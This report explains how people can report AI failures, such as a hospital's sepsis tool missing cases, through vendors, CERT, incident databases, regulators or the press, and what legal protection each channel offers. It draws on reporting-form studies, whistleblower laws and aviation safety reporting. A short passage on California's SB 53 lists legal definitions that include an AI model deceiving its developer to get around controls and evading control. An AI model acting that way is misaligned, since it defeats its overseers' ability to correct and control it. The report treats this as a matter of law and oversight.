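The doctor doesn't have to begin with a public post. The same finding could go to the vendor, a body that coordinates security reports, a public database of AI failures, a regulator or a journalist. The choice affects both the reporter's legal protection and the chance that somebody fixes the tool. In the United States, the channels usually compare like this:

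| Channel | Legal protection | Anonymity | Who sees the report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A complaint sent only to the vendor isn't defamation, and a safe harbor may cover the testing | Sometimes, but an account or patient data may identify the reporter | The vendor and any company that runs its reporting program | The vendor ignores the report or suspends the account |
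| CERT Coordination Center | No special immunity | Yes | CERT, the affected vendors and often, later, the public | CERT handles security flaws and may decline anything else |
| Public incident database | Strong for the database, none for the reporter | Depends on the database | Anyone | A mistaken entry stays easy to find |
| Regulator | A privilege against defamation claims, and sometimes protection from retaliation | Often | Officials, perhaps the vendor, and sometimes people who request public records | The regulator lacks the power to act, or doesn't use it |
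| Press | Few whistleblower laws apply | If the journalist agrees | Anyone | The reporter loses control of the wording |

The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of security flaws to the affected vendors and normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It gives the vendor the reporter's name unless the reporter objects. It is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer or when one flaw affects several vendors' products. CERT would probably take a report that the sepsis tool leaks patient records, but not one that it catches too few cases of sepsis.

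Anonymity may protect the doctor less than it seems to. Only a few people at the hospital know that the tool missed 33 of 100 cases, so leaving off the doctor's name may not hide who sent the report. A vendor can also sue an unnamed poster and ask the court to order the website to identify them, though many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit.

### The FLARE-AI study

In the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four were forms for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI products, and three belonged to security organizations: CERT, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and MITRE. The other five were three public databases, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, and a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The OECD framework has no public form yet.

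Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT and the AI Incident Database. All but CISA, MITRE and OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content had a way to make a reported problem public. Even then, the program's rules may control when the reporter can publish. Eight coordinated with other organizations, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53.

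Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and six from incident databases, but nobody from a hospital or a patients' group. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

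FLARE-AI is the team's attempt to satisfy both groups with one form. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30.

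The reporter can then download the finished report without sending it to anyone, or choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and send it to several at once. The system does not keep a central copy. The team's list of design changes says contact details are optional, but the technical appendix still lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields. Anyone who needs anonymity should therefore check the live form first.

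The team tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form isn't designed to meet a legal duty to report to a regulator.

The study acknowledges that a better form doesn't settle researchers' liability or give them a safe harbor. The form can't waive a confidentiality clause, authorize testing or stop a vendor from closing an account. Sending one report to several recipients can increase the risk. If the doctor selects the vendor, CERT and two databases, the accusation reaches three organizations besides the vendor, and each delivery could count as publication. If one of the databases posts the report immediately, the doctor may also break a promise to give the vendor time to respond.

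The form has a field for policies the problem may violate. The team changed its label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the old wording seemed to accuse the reporter. But the study's sample report, about extracting part of a model's weights, still contains the statement that the attack "potentially violates terms of service regarding reverse engineering". A researcher who sent that to the vendor would give it a written admission. It is safer to use the field for what the model did wrong and to ask a lawyer how to describe the testing.

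### How incident databases limit their exposure

The AI Incident Database stores copies of news articles, court filings and other public documents. Its editors write a short title and description for each incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that they record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

The database lists companies as the "alleged developer" and "alleged deployer" of a system, and its editors match their wording to the evidence. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and still describe the wrongdoing as alleged if the case settles without an admission. They state an event as fact if the company has admitted it, and a violation as fact if a court or regulator has found one. This is fair to vendors and makes the entries easier to defend. But "alleged" is not a complete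 defense, so editors who summarize a lawsuit may also need the fair report privilege.

The copied articles have much stronger protection in the United States. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The AI Incident Database holds a full copy of Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Defamation Suit Brought By ShotSpotter Against Vice Media* (2022), which criticizes ShotSpotter much more harshly than the database's editors would. ShotSpotter could sue Techdirt if it thought the article was defamatory, but section 230 would probably defeat a claim against the database for copying it.

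Section 230 doesn't cover the titles and descriptions the editors write, and it doesn't stop copyright claims. It also doesn't protect the original author. If the doctor writes "the vendor lied" in a post and the database copies it, the vendor can still sue the doctor.

The database may not record the hospital's finding as an incident. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event in which AI contributed to harm or nearly did, and they classify aggregate figures without identifiable events as an "issue", so the count of 67 out of 100 would probably be an issue. The father's death could qualify as an incident if a public source linked it to the missing alert. The editors would ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way if the tool had not failed, and the family may be unable to answer that.

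An entry doesn't guarantee a response either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyzed 962 incidents in the database and found that an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Responses depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. A database is therefore useful for preserving a public record but poorly suited to urgent warnings.

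### Complaints to authorities

A complaint to a regulator usually has more protection from a defamation claim than the same words in an online post. The protection comes from a privilege, a rule that shields statements made in particular settings. An absolute privilege applies even if the speaker acted with malice, but a speaker can lose a qualified privilege by acting with malice, which in many states includes knowing that the statement was false.

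The type of privilege varies by state and sometimes by agency. California gives an absolute privilege to communications meant to prompt official action, but since 2021 it has excluded false police reports made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Constitution doesn't require states to make the privilege absolute. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the right to petition the government did not give absolute immunity to a man who had sent President Reagan allegedly libelous letters about a candidate for US attorney.

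The privilege probably won't cover a copy of the complaint that the doctor posts on LinkedIn or sends to a journalist. It may not defeat a contract claim either. A separate federal law protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That law doesn't protect someone who sends the vendor's validation study to a newspaper.

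Federal health privacy rules also treat regulators and the press differently. They let hospital staff give patient information to a health oversight agency or their own lawyer if they believe in good faith that the hospital's care may endanger patients. The rules have no equivalent exception for journalists.

The reporter also has to choose an authority that can act. For the sepsis tool, that might be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it treats the tool as a medical device, or the state health department if the hospital keeps using it unsafely. The Federal Trade Commission handles misleading advertising, so the reporter could send it a complaint about the 90 percent claim once someone has checked how the vendor counted.

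### California's public channel and developers' duties

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a separate channel for AI incidents. Members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies as a "critical safety incident", and must indicate whether the developer was using the model internally.

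The last term is narrow. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

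A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that assists with weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evades control.

The law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, so the sepsis tool almost certainly falls outside it. A chatbot that gave one patient fatal advice about a drug dose probably falls outside it too, even if its model was large enough, because bad advice isn't one of the four kinds of incident. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials can pass them to other agencies, the legislature or the federal government.

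The same law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report starting January 1, 2027, the same day Illinois' SB 315 takes effect. These laws don't require the doctor to report anything, but the doctor can't assume that the vendor has reported the incident.

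The EU's AI Act will require both vendors and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. If a system leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, the vendor will have to tell the national authority once it establishes that a link to the system is at least reasonably likely. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. A deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the vendor immediately, and then the authority.

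These duties depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which a 2026 amendment postponed. The rules will now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Even then, most reports of patient harm from a medical device will fall under the EU's existing device rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

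### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 also protects some of the people who work for developers of these large models. A developer can't retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An employee who wins a case under these rules can recover legal fees.

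But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who hears about a fault would not qualify. It protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's own managers or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include the press or name the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who wants this protection should therefore write to the Attorney General instead of relying on the public portal. California's older whistleblower law protects a wider group of employees but generally requires them to have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

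The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither had become law when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) described them that August, and there appears to be no report of either passing since.

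The U.S. Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect an employee or contractor who reported a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. The employer would not have to be an AI company, so the hospital doctor would qualify. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. They would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days.

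The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people within the reporter's own workplace. It would not protect the doctor for reporting to a journalist, a public database or the vendor, which is a different company. It also would not stop the vendor from suing for defamation, because it bans only retaliation at work.

The bill would also prevent contracts from waiving its protections. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Under the bill, such an agreement could not remove an employee's protection for reporting a danger to a regulator, but it might still stop them from giving an interview.

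The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants, who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through their work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities failed to act within the required time or the danger is imminent. Someone who meets its conditions has a defense to claims for defamation, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly provides such a defense.

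But a tool can perform badly without breaching any law the directive covers. The directive also leaves out most people with no work connection to the problem, such as ordinary users and the patient's family. An independent researcher who tests a public chatbot probably falls outside it too.

### A channel for each person in the hospital case

The doctor should report to the hospital first, in writing, through its patient-safety process. The hospital can change the alert threshold or switch off the tool without waiting for the vendor, and is better placed to ask how the vendor arrived at 90 percent. If the hospital does nothing, the doctor should turn next to the state health department or the FDA, because of the privilege for complaints and the exception for patient records. California bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who make patient-safety complaints to the hospital or a government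 agency, but other states' laws differ. Going to the press is riskier for the doctor and should usually come last.

The hospital should send the vendor its count and its definitions of a missed and a confirmed case. The contract may require prompt notice of a fault, and the vendor can warn other customers. The hospital should also check whether a death or injury triggers a legal duty to report. If the vendor doesn't act, the hospital can report the problem to the FDA, whose findings could reach hospitals that would never see a private complaint.

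The researcher should also report to the vendor first, but state a publication date, and then publish in a peer-reviewed journal. The vendor may explain 25 of the 33 misses, and a journal can print the definitions and limitations that a database summary would leave out. After publication, the researcher can submit the paper to an incident database as an issue. The researcher should report to CERT only if the work also uncovers a security flaw.

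The hospital and the state health department are the best places for the family to begin. The family can describe what happened without having to prove that the tool caused the death, and the department may be able to demand records that they can't get. They should also see a malpractice lawyer early, because the deadline to sue can pass while a regulator investigates. The press is a better option once they have sued, because of the fair report privilege.

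An employee of the vendor who knows that the 90 percent figure is misleading should talk to a lawyer before copying any documents. SB 53 won't help, because the vendor doesn't train a model large enough for the law to cover. A confidential complaint to the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission is probably the safest way to get the figure investigated, but the lawyer should first check which state or federal law, if any, would protect the employee's job.

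## Judging how many reports are lost

If the hospital doctor finds the 33 missed cases, reads the contracts and decides to say nothing, there will be no lawyer's letter, court case or database entry. Someone who counted lawsuits would conclude that the law had made no difference.

Asking people why they stayed silent helps only partly. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017) that researchers may drop a project for several reasons at once and be unable to separate them. People may also give a false reason. A doctor might blame the hospital's lawyers because that sounds better than having been too busy to write the report, or claim to have been busy because admitting fear is embarrassing.

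Legal threats that silence a researcher are especially hard to find, because a researcher who gives in to a lawyer's letter has little reason to publicize it and may have signed a promise not to. Sometimes researchers stay silent without receiving a letter. Schaufele (2022) points out in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws* that the prospect of a lawsuit alone can change what people do.

Some people who suspected an AI failure but kept quiet were mistaken about it, so a count of everyone who kept quiet would include people whose reports would have falsely accused a vendor.

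### Surveys of security researchers

Three surveys asked security researchers, who look for weaknesses in software, about legal risk, though none was about AI. One appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), which a volunteer group wrote after NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, brought companies and researchers together. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran another. The newest is a pilot survey by Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*.

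| Survey | Who answered | Fear or threats | Effect on their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 researchers | 60% named possible legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting | 4% typically told nobody about a flaw |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 researchers | 49% had feared legal action, and 22% had received a threat | Over 38% said legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular product |
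| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | About half had received a legal threat | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work |

The 60 percent figure is the share of researchers who ticked legal threats when asked which reasons for hesitation came to mind. They could tick as many of the seven options as they liked, and the others included criminals misusing the flaw, an unsupportive employer and the time involved. The figure is easily misread as the share who might decline to work with a vendor because of legal threats. Simpson cited it that way in July 2026, and NTIA's own summary describes it in much the same way.

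Most of these researchers evidently hesitated and then reported anyway, since 92 percent generally told the vendor or an intermediary. The NTIA group concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclose. The 4 percent figure could still understate how often researchers stay silent, because it describes their usual behavior and would not include someone who reported nine flaws but not the tenth. The group also recruited through social media, the press and industry contacts, and expected to reach mainly people who already knew about disclosure, so it was unlikely to hear from anyone whom a legal threat had driven out of the field.

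Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about an earlier decision, whether to study a product at all. To avoid suggesting an answer, they mixed a statement about legal challenges with four about ordinary obstacles, such as lack of time or data. Respondents were about 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal statement as with the others. More than 15 people described giving up on a target. One "sat on a vuln for a decade", but others published anonymously, so their reports were not lost.

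The answers were not always consistent. Of the people who had feared legal action, 31 percent disagreed that this fear had kept them from studying a product, while a quarter of those who said they had never feared it agreed that it had. Perhaps some people in the second group avoided risky products so carefully that they never had to worry, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one percentage.

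The response rate is a bigger problem. The team invited 1,369 people and got 110 usable responses. About 42 of those respondents reported avoiding a product. If nobody else invited had ever avoided one, the true share would be 3 percent rather than 38 percent. That assumption is extreme, and the invitation mentioned only "challenges", so it shouldn't have attracted people with legal troubles in particular.

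By contrast, Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey as one about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them. Of the respondents who had faced a legal threat, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. This is encouraging, but it covers only work that already existed when the threat arrived. The 44 percent figure also doesn't measure legal fear alone, because it includes people who feared criminal gangs.

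Together, the surveys are fairly good evidence that legal risk affects what some security researchers choose to test, but much weaker evidence that it keeps many findings from being reported.

### Asking companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested how companies respond when researchers ask for permission to test a product's security. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software. The team excluded companies that might never have received the request, and exchanges that it had ended itself, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Of the remaining 53 companies, 15 gave permission, 5 refused, 10 discussed the request without deciding and 23 never answered.

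The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independents got it from two of 20. Permission often came with conditions. Four companies wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a nondisclosure agreement.

The academics' advantage may be smaller than it looks. Fifteen of the 33 companies they approached had a public policy on reporting flaws, compared with three of the 20 the independents approached, and companies with a policy seemed more willing to agree. Still, the low numbers suggest that most companies prefer to keep the option of legal action. This fits the more recent finding that only about one in five AI companies had a safe harbor clause.

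The experiment doesn't show that the companies that ignored the request would have sued anyone, or that any researcher gave up as a result.

### First-hand accounts from AI researchers

The 2024 safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues is more directly relevant because its accounts come from people who test AI models. It also reports that some researchers delayed disclosure, and that findings shared only within a small group were harder for others to reproduce. A count of published papers would miss these partial losses.

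But some researchers in these accounts described problems other than legal risk. Some were unsure whether it was responsible to publish a method for attacking a model, and some worried about how other researchers would react. Others thought a company's response depended on whether they knew someone who worked there. A promise not to sue would solve only some of these problems, and informal accounts can't show how common they are.

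### Counting known threats

disclose.io's *Research Threats* archive listed 75 confirmed threats against security researchers as of July 6, 2026. The entries run from 2000 to 2026, and none describes a dispute over an AI system.

That zero doesn't mean AI companies never threaten researchers. The archive covers security research, so a dispute over a chatbot's medical advice would probably not qualify. It also omits some cases that might qualify, such as Eurostar's suggestion that researchers who found flaws in its chatbot were attempting blackmail. It has eight entries for 2015 and none for 2025. The archive invites readers to submit missing incidents, so a blank year may mean only that nobody submitted any.

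The archive's total of 75 is not an upper limit on threats in general either. About 47 of the 90 researchers who answered Doe and Whittaker's survey had received a legal threat, and a survey that small is unlikely to have reached most of the threatened researchers in the world. Turning the archive's total into a rate would also require knowing how many researchers reported flaws over those 26 years. Seventy-five threats would be alarming for 1,000 reports, but much less so for a million.

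The total even includes some entries that would not belong in a stricter count. One dispute in Missouri appears twice because the archive added a second entry when the journalist involved went public. Another entry concerns a bank that closed a researcher's credit card account.

The outcomes also vary, and a report is lost only when the research stays unpublished. HID Global's threat in 2007 led to a canceled talk and unpublished research. Volkswagen obtained an English court order in 2013 that delayed a paper by two years. In many other cases, the researchers published despite the threat.

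### What happened after the law changed

Changes in the law offer evidence that doesn't depend on people's own explanations. If fear of lawsuits holds back criticism, criticism should increase after a state makes critics harder to sue. By 2026, 40 US states and the District of Columbia had adopted laws that do this, known as anti-SLAPP laws. Because they did so in different years, economists can compare companies in states that had just passed a law with companies in states that had not.

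*When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2026) used this method mainly to study the return shareholders demand from companies. It also found that companies in states with a new law received more negative news coverage and worse employee ratings on Glassdoor. *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Chen and Li) likewise found that media coverage became more negative. *Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) found that companies' toxic emissions fell after states adopted these laws. Companies may have cut emissions because they expected closer scrutiny, but the study did not measure whether anyone spoke up.

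Hotel reviews are closer to an ordinary user's complaint about a chatbot. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 stopped US businesses from enforcing contract terms that forbid honest customer reviews. *Can Regulation Restore Authenticity?*, by Sanatizadeh, Burtch and colleagues, compares how TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in the US and in other countries changed after the law passed. The study used more than 2 million reviews, according to INFORMS's *When Businesses Can’t Silence Reviews, Consumers Tell the Truth, New Study Finds*. Reviews of US hotels became longer and more negative. Ratings fell most at less reputable hotels and those with strong competitors, which presumably had the most to gain from silencing guests.

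In another study, Kesari estimated that a similar state law in Illinois had only a small effect, adding about 30 negative reviews a month (abstract on the website Private Law Theory). Unlike the federal law, the Illinois law makes no exception for abusive or false reviews, so some of the added reviews may have been unfair.

On balance, these studies suggest that legal risk sometimes suppresses criticism of companies, but they can't be used to estimate how many reports of AI failures are lost. A more negative review isn't necessarily more accurate. Hotel guests can also write reviews from their own experience, whereas the researcher in the sepsis case needs patient records, which no anti-SLAPP law provides. These laws also do little for a researcher who fears losing an account or a hospital that fears losing an indemnity.

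Protecting critics may also have drawbacks. Schaufele estimated that anti-SLAPP laws in Canada reduced construction investment by roughly $60 million a month in the average city, though the paper's abstract gives $80 million. The proposed reason is that developers expected more opposition to their projects. But developers were involved in only five of the 52 cases in which Ontario courts considered anti-SLAPP motions between 2016 and 2021, so such a large effect is a little surprising. An AI vendor could also hold back a useful product if it expected false accusations it couldn't challenge, but a study of house building is weak evidence for that.

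### Other reasons for silence

Some people would stay silent even if nobody could sue them. Many of the AI researchers the FLARE-AI team consulted in 2025 didn't know where to send a report. The effort involved can also discourage people. A careful report on the sepsis tool means rereading 100 charts, and the doctor gets no reward for it. The doctor may also suspect that the hospital's own alert threshold caused the misses, and prefer to say nothing until someone has checked.

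The NTIA survey suggests that bad experiences with vendors often lead people to publicize flaws rather than discourage them from reporting again. More than a quarter of its respondents had published a flaw because a vendor missed a deadline.

Commercial dependence affected the permission experiment. Three researchers who had agreed to contact companies later withdrew, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues report that two of them feared retaliation from companies they worked with, some of which funded their projects. A hospital that relies on one vendor for its patient records may also fear retaliation, even if its contract allows it to report failures.

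Fear of losing one's job is harder to separate from fear of legal action, because the employer often decides how to respond to a legal threat. One researcher who delayed publication gave Doe and Whittaker this reason: "My company didn’t want to deal with legal intimidation". The employer may have feared the legal threat, while the researcher mainly feared acting without the employer's support.

People who mention legal risk may also have other reasons for staying silent, so better law would not necessarily recover all their reports. Suppose 40 people keep accurate findings to themselves and mention legal risk. Removing that risk could produce 40 more reports if it was the only obstacle for all of them, but perhaps only 10 if 30 of them also lacked the time or feared for their jobs.

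Any estimate also has to allow for the many AI failures that people do publish. One study of the AI Incident Database covered 962 incidents. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 studies that exposed weaknesses in released AI models, several of them their own. Legal risk clearly hasn't stopped public criticism of AI, but a thousand published reports could exist alongside 100 lost ones or 10,000. Those 20 or so studies also concern models that outsiders could use, so they are poor evidence about tools that only hospitals can buy.

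### Who is likely to stay silent

Legal fear probably prevents relatively few reports from ordinary users. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms discussed earlier do not ban criticism outright, and a user who gets a bad answer is more likely to close the window than to consult a lawyer. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because, in the hotel studies, businesses may have silenced customers who had even less at stake. Legal concerns may also matter more to a family preparing to sue over a patient's death, because its lawyer may advise it not to speak publicly.

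The evidence is strongest for researchers. The risks of legal action and of losing an account very probably stop or change some tests of AI systems. More reports are probably lost because nobody runs the test than because nobody publishes the finished results. Independent researchers seem more exposed than academics, who can often turn to a university's lawyers. But the 38 percent figure from 2017 shouldn't be applied to AI. Many AI tests only involve asking a chatbot questions, which is legally safer than taking apart a locked device, but a vendor can stop them more easily by closing the account.

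Journalists often receive threats but usually seem to publish anyway. About 12 of the 22 journalists in the 2026 survey had received a threat, and Doe and Whittaker mention a larger 2023 survey in which nearly half reported threats against themselves or their organizations. The rise in negative coverage after anti-SLAPP laws suggests that some stories had gone unpublished or been softened. For AI coverage, the most likely effects are cautious edits and the loss of stories that a freelancer or small outlet can't afford to defend. A large newspaper with its own lawyers probably drops few well-documented stories.

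The most important lost reports may be those from deployers, but the evidence about deployers is the weakest. A hospital has records that no outsider can see, and it may have an indemnity, an insurance policy and a business relationship to protect. None of the surveys described here sampled hospitals or police forces as users of AI. Deployers plausibly keep many failures to themselves, but embarrassment and dependence on the vendor could explain this just as well as the law.

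### A study that could settle it

A better study would start when someone first suspects a failure. The team running it could recruit hospital quality reviewers, AI researchers and journalists, and ask them to log each suspected failure confidentially, with the evidence. Six months later, the team would find out whom the participants had told. Experts who didn't know whom they had told would judge whether each finding was accurate.

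To separate the effect of legal fear on reporting from that of the effort involved, the team could randomly assign participants to four groups. One would get free legal advice and insurance against the cost of a lawsuit, another would get help with writing and sending reports, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. If legal fear matters, people with legal protection should report more of their accurate findings. The team should also count inaccurate accusations, because vendors could reasonably object if those rose faster than accurate reports.

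Suppose people normally report 30 percent of their accurate findings and legal protection raises this to 40 percent. The study would need about 710 accurate findings, half of them from people with legal protection, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would need more if a few participants supplied most of the findings.

Hospitals would need a different trial, because insurance wouldn't restore a lost indemnity. Vendors could agree to give half the participating hospitals, chosen at random, a contract clause that lets them publish failure rates without losing their indemnity. If vendors refused, a change in the law could allow a before-and-after comparison, as one did for aviation reporting in Denmark.

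The study would also have to account for tests that researchers never run. Researchers could register their plans before learning whether a vendor had granted them a safe harbor, so the team could see which plans they dropped. Interviews would help the team decide what to ask the researchers. Park, in *Research on legal risk experiences*, has invited researchers to describe times when they had to think seriously about legal risk, even if nothing came of it.

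The confidential log would create its own legal risk, because it would list failures that hospitals already knew about and a patient's lawyer might try to obtain it. The team would need to decide how to protect the log before anyone wrote in it. The team would also have to warn the hospital about any failure that put patients in immediate danger, even if the participant wanted to stay silent. It would then have to leave that failure out of the comparison.

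## How aviation, medicine and product safety protect reports

Aviation has kept a confidential log of safety problems since 1976, and medicine and product safety have their own rules to stop a report from being used against the person who made it. All three fields have to balance the reporter's safety against the public's need to know what went wrong, and they do so in very different ways.

### Confidential reports to NASA

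On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

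The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because people might not trust an agency that could also punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Anyone can send a report, but pilots sent 69 percent of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026.

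NASA removes the names of the reporter and anyone else involved. It returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend their license if they meet certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. They must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and they can use the receipt to prove the date.

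These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns people not to use the system for either, because it forwards such reports to the authorities with names attached. The FAA also won't waive a penalty if the event shows that the person isn't competent to hold the license. And the waiver binds only the FAA, so a manufacturer could still sue a pilot over a false report if it could find out who wrote it.

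The public can search a database of reports with the identifying details removed. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. They usually include the aircraft model, which can be valuable. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, journalists found reports from the previous autumn in which pilots described the plane's nose dropping unexpectedly.

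The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA credits it with contributing to collision-avoidance equipment and to the rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The number of reports is also weak evidence of safety. NASA welcomed a record of more than 100,000 reports in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, but the same figure could mean that more was going wrong.

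### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark offers better evidence because its rules changed twice. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal what was in its safety reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new system, which started that August.

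The law made it an offense for pilots, air traffic controllers and some other aviation staff not to report a safety problem. In return, someone who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and discipline over what the report contains. As in the United States, there are exceptions, including accidents, sabotage and substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) also lists gross negligence and notes that an employer can still retrain someone or take them off duty for safety reasons. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality can be punished.

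Air traffic control reports rose from 15 to 980 in the first year, according to GAIN, an international aviation safety network. The increase is somewhat misleading because the earlier 15 were apparently all cases in which aircraft had come too close to each other, and reports of that kind roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned events that controllers had not previously been reporting. Denmark told other governments in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that reports from pilots rose by more than 75 percent.

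Even a tripling can't be credited to immunity alone, because reporting became compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time. The air traffic control company also briefed its staff at length and told people who filed reports what it had done about them. The fall after 1997 is probably cleaner evidence that confidentiality matters, since the penalties had not changed. FlightGlobal, citing the Dutch air traffic control agency, reports a similar effect on incident reporting after police prosecuted three controllers in 2000.

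The reports seem to have been useful. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and recorded cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003 before falling to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, slightly above the 2002 figure, which suggests that the fall was not due to pilots becoming less willing to report.

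The Danish public sees much less than the American public, because the regulator publishes only anonymized annual reports. One good reason may be the country's small size. Denmark had just over 6,000 aviation license holders, so colleagues could easily recognize the author of a detailed account.

### Gag clauses in hospital software

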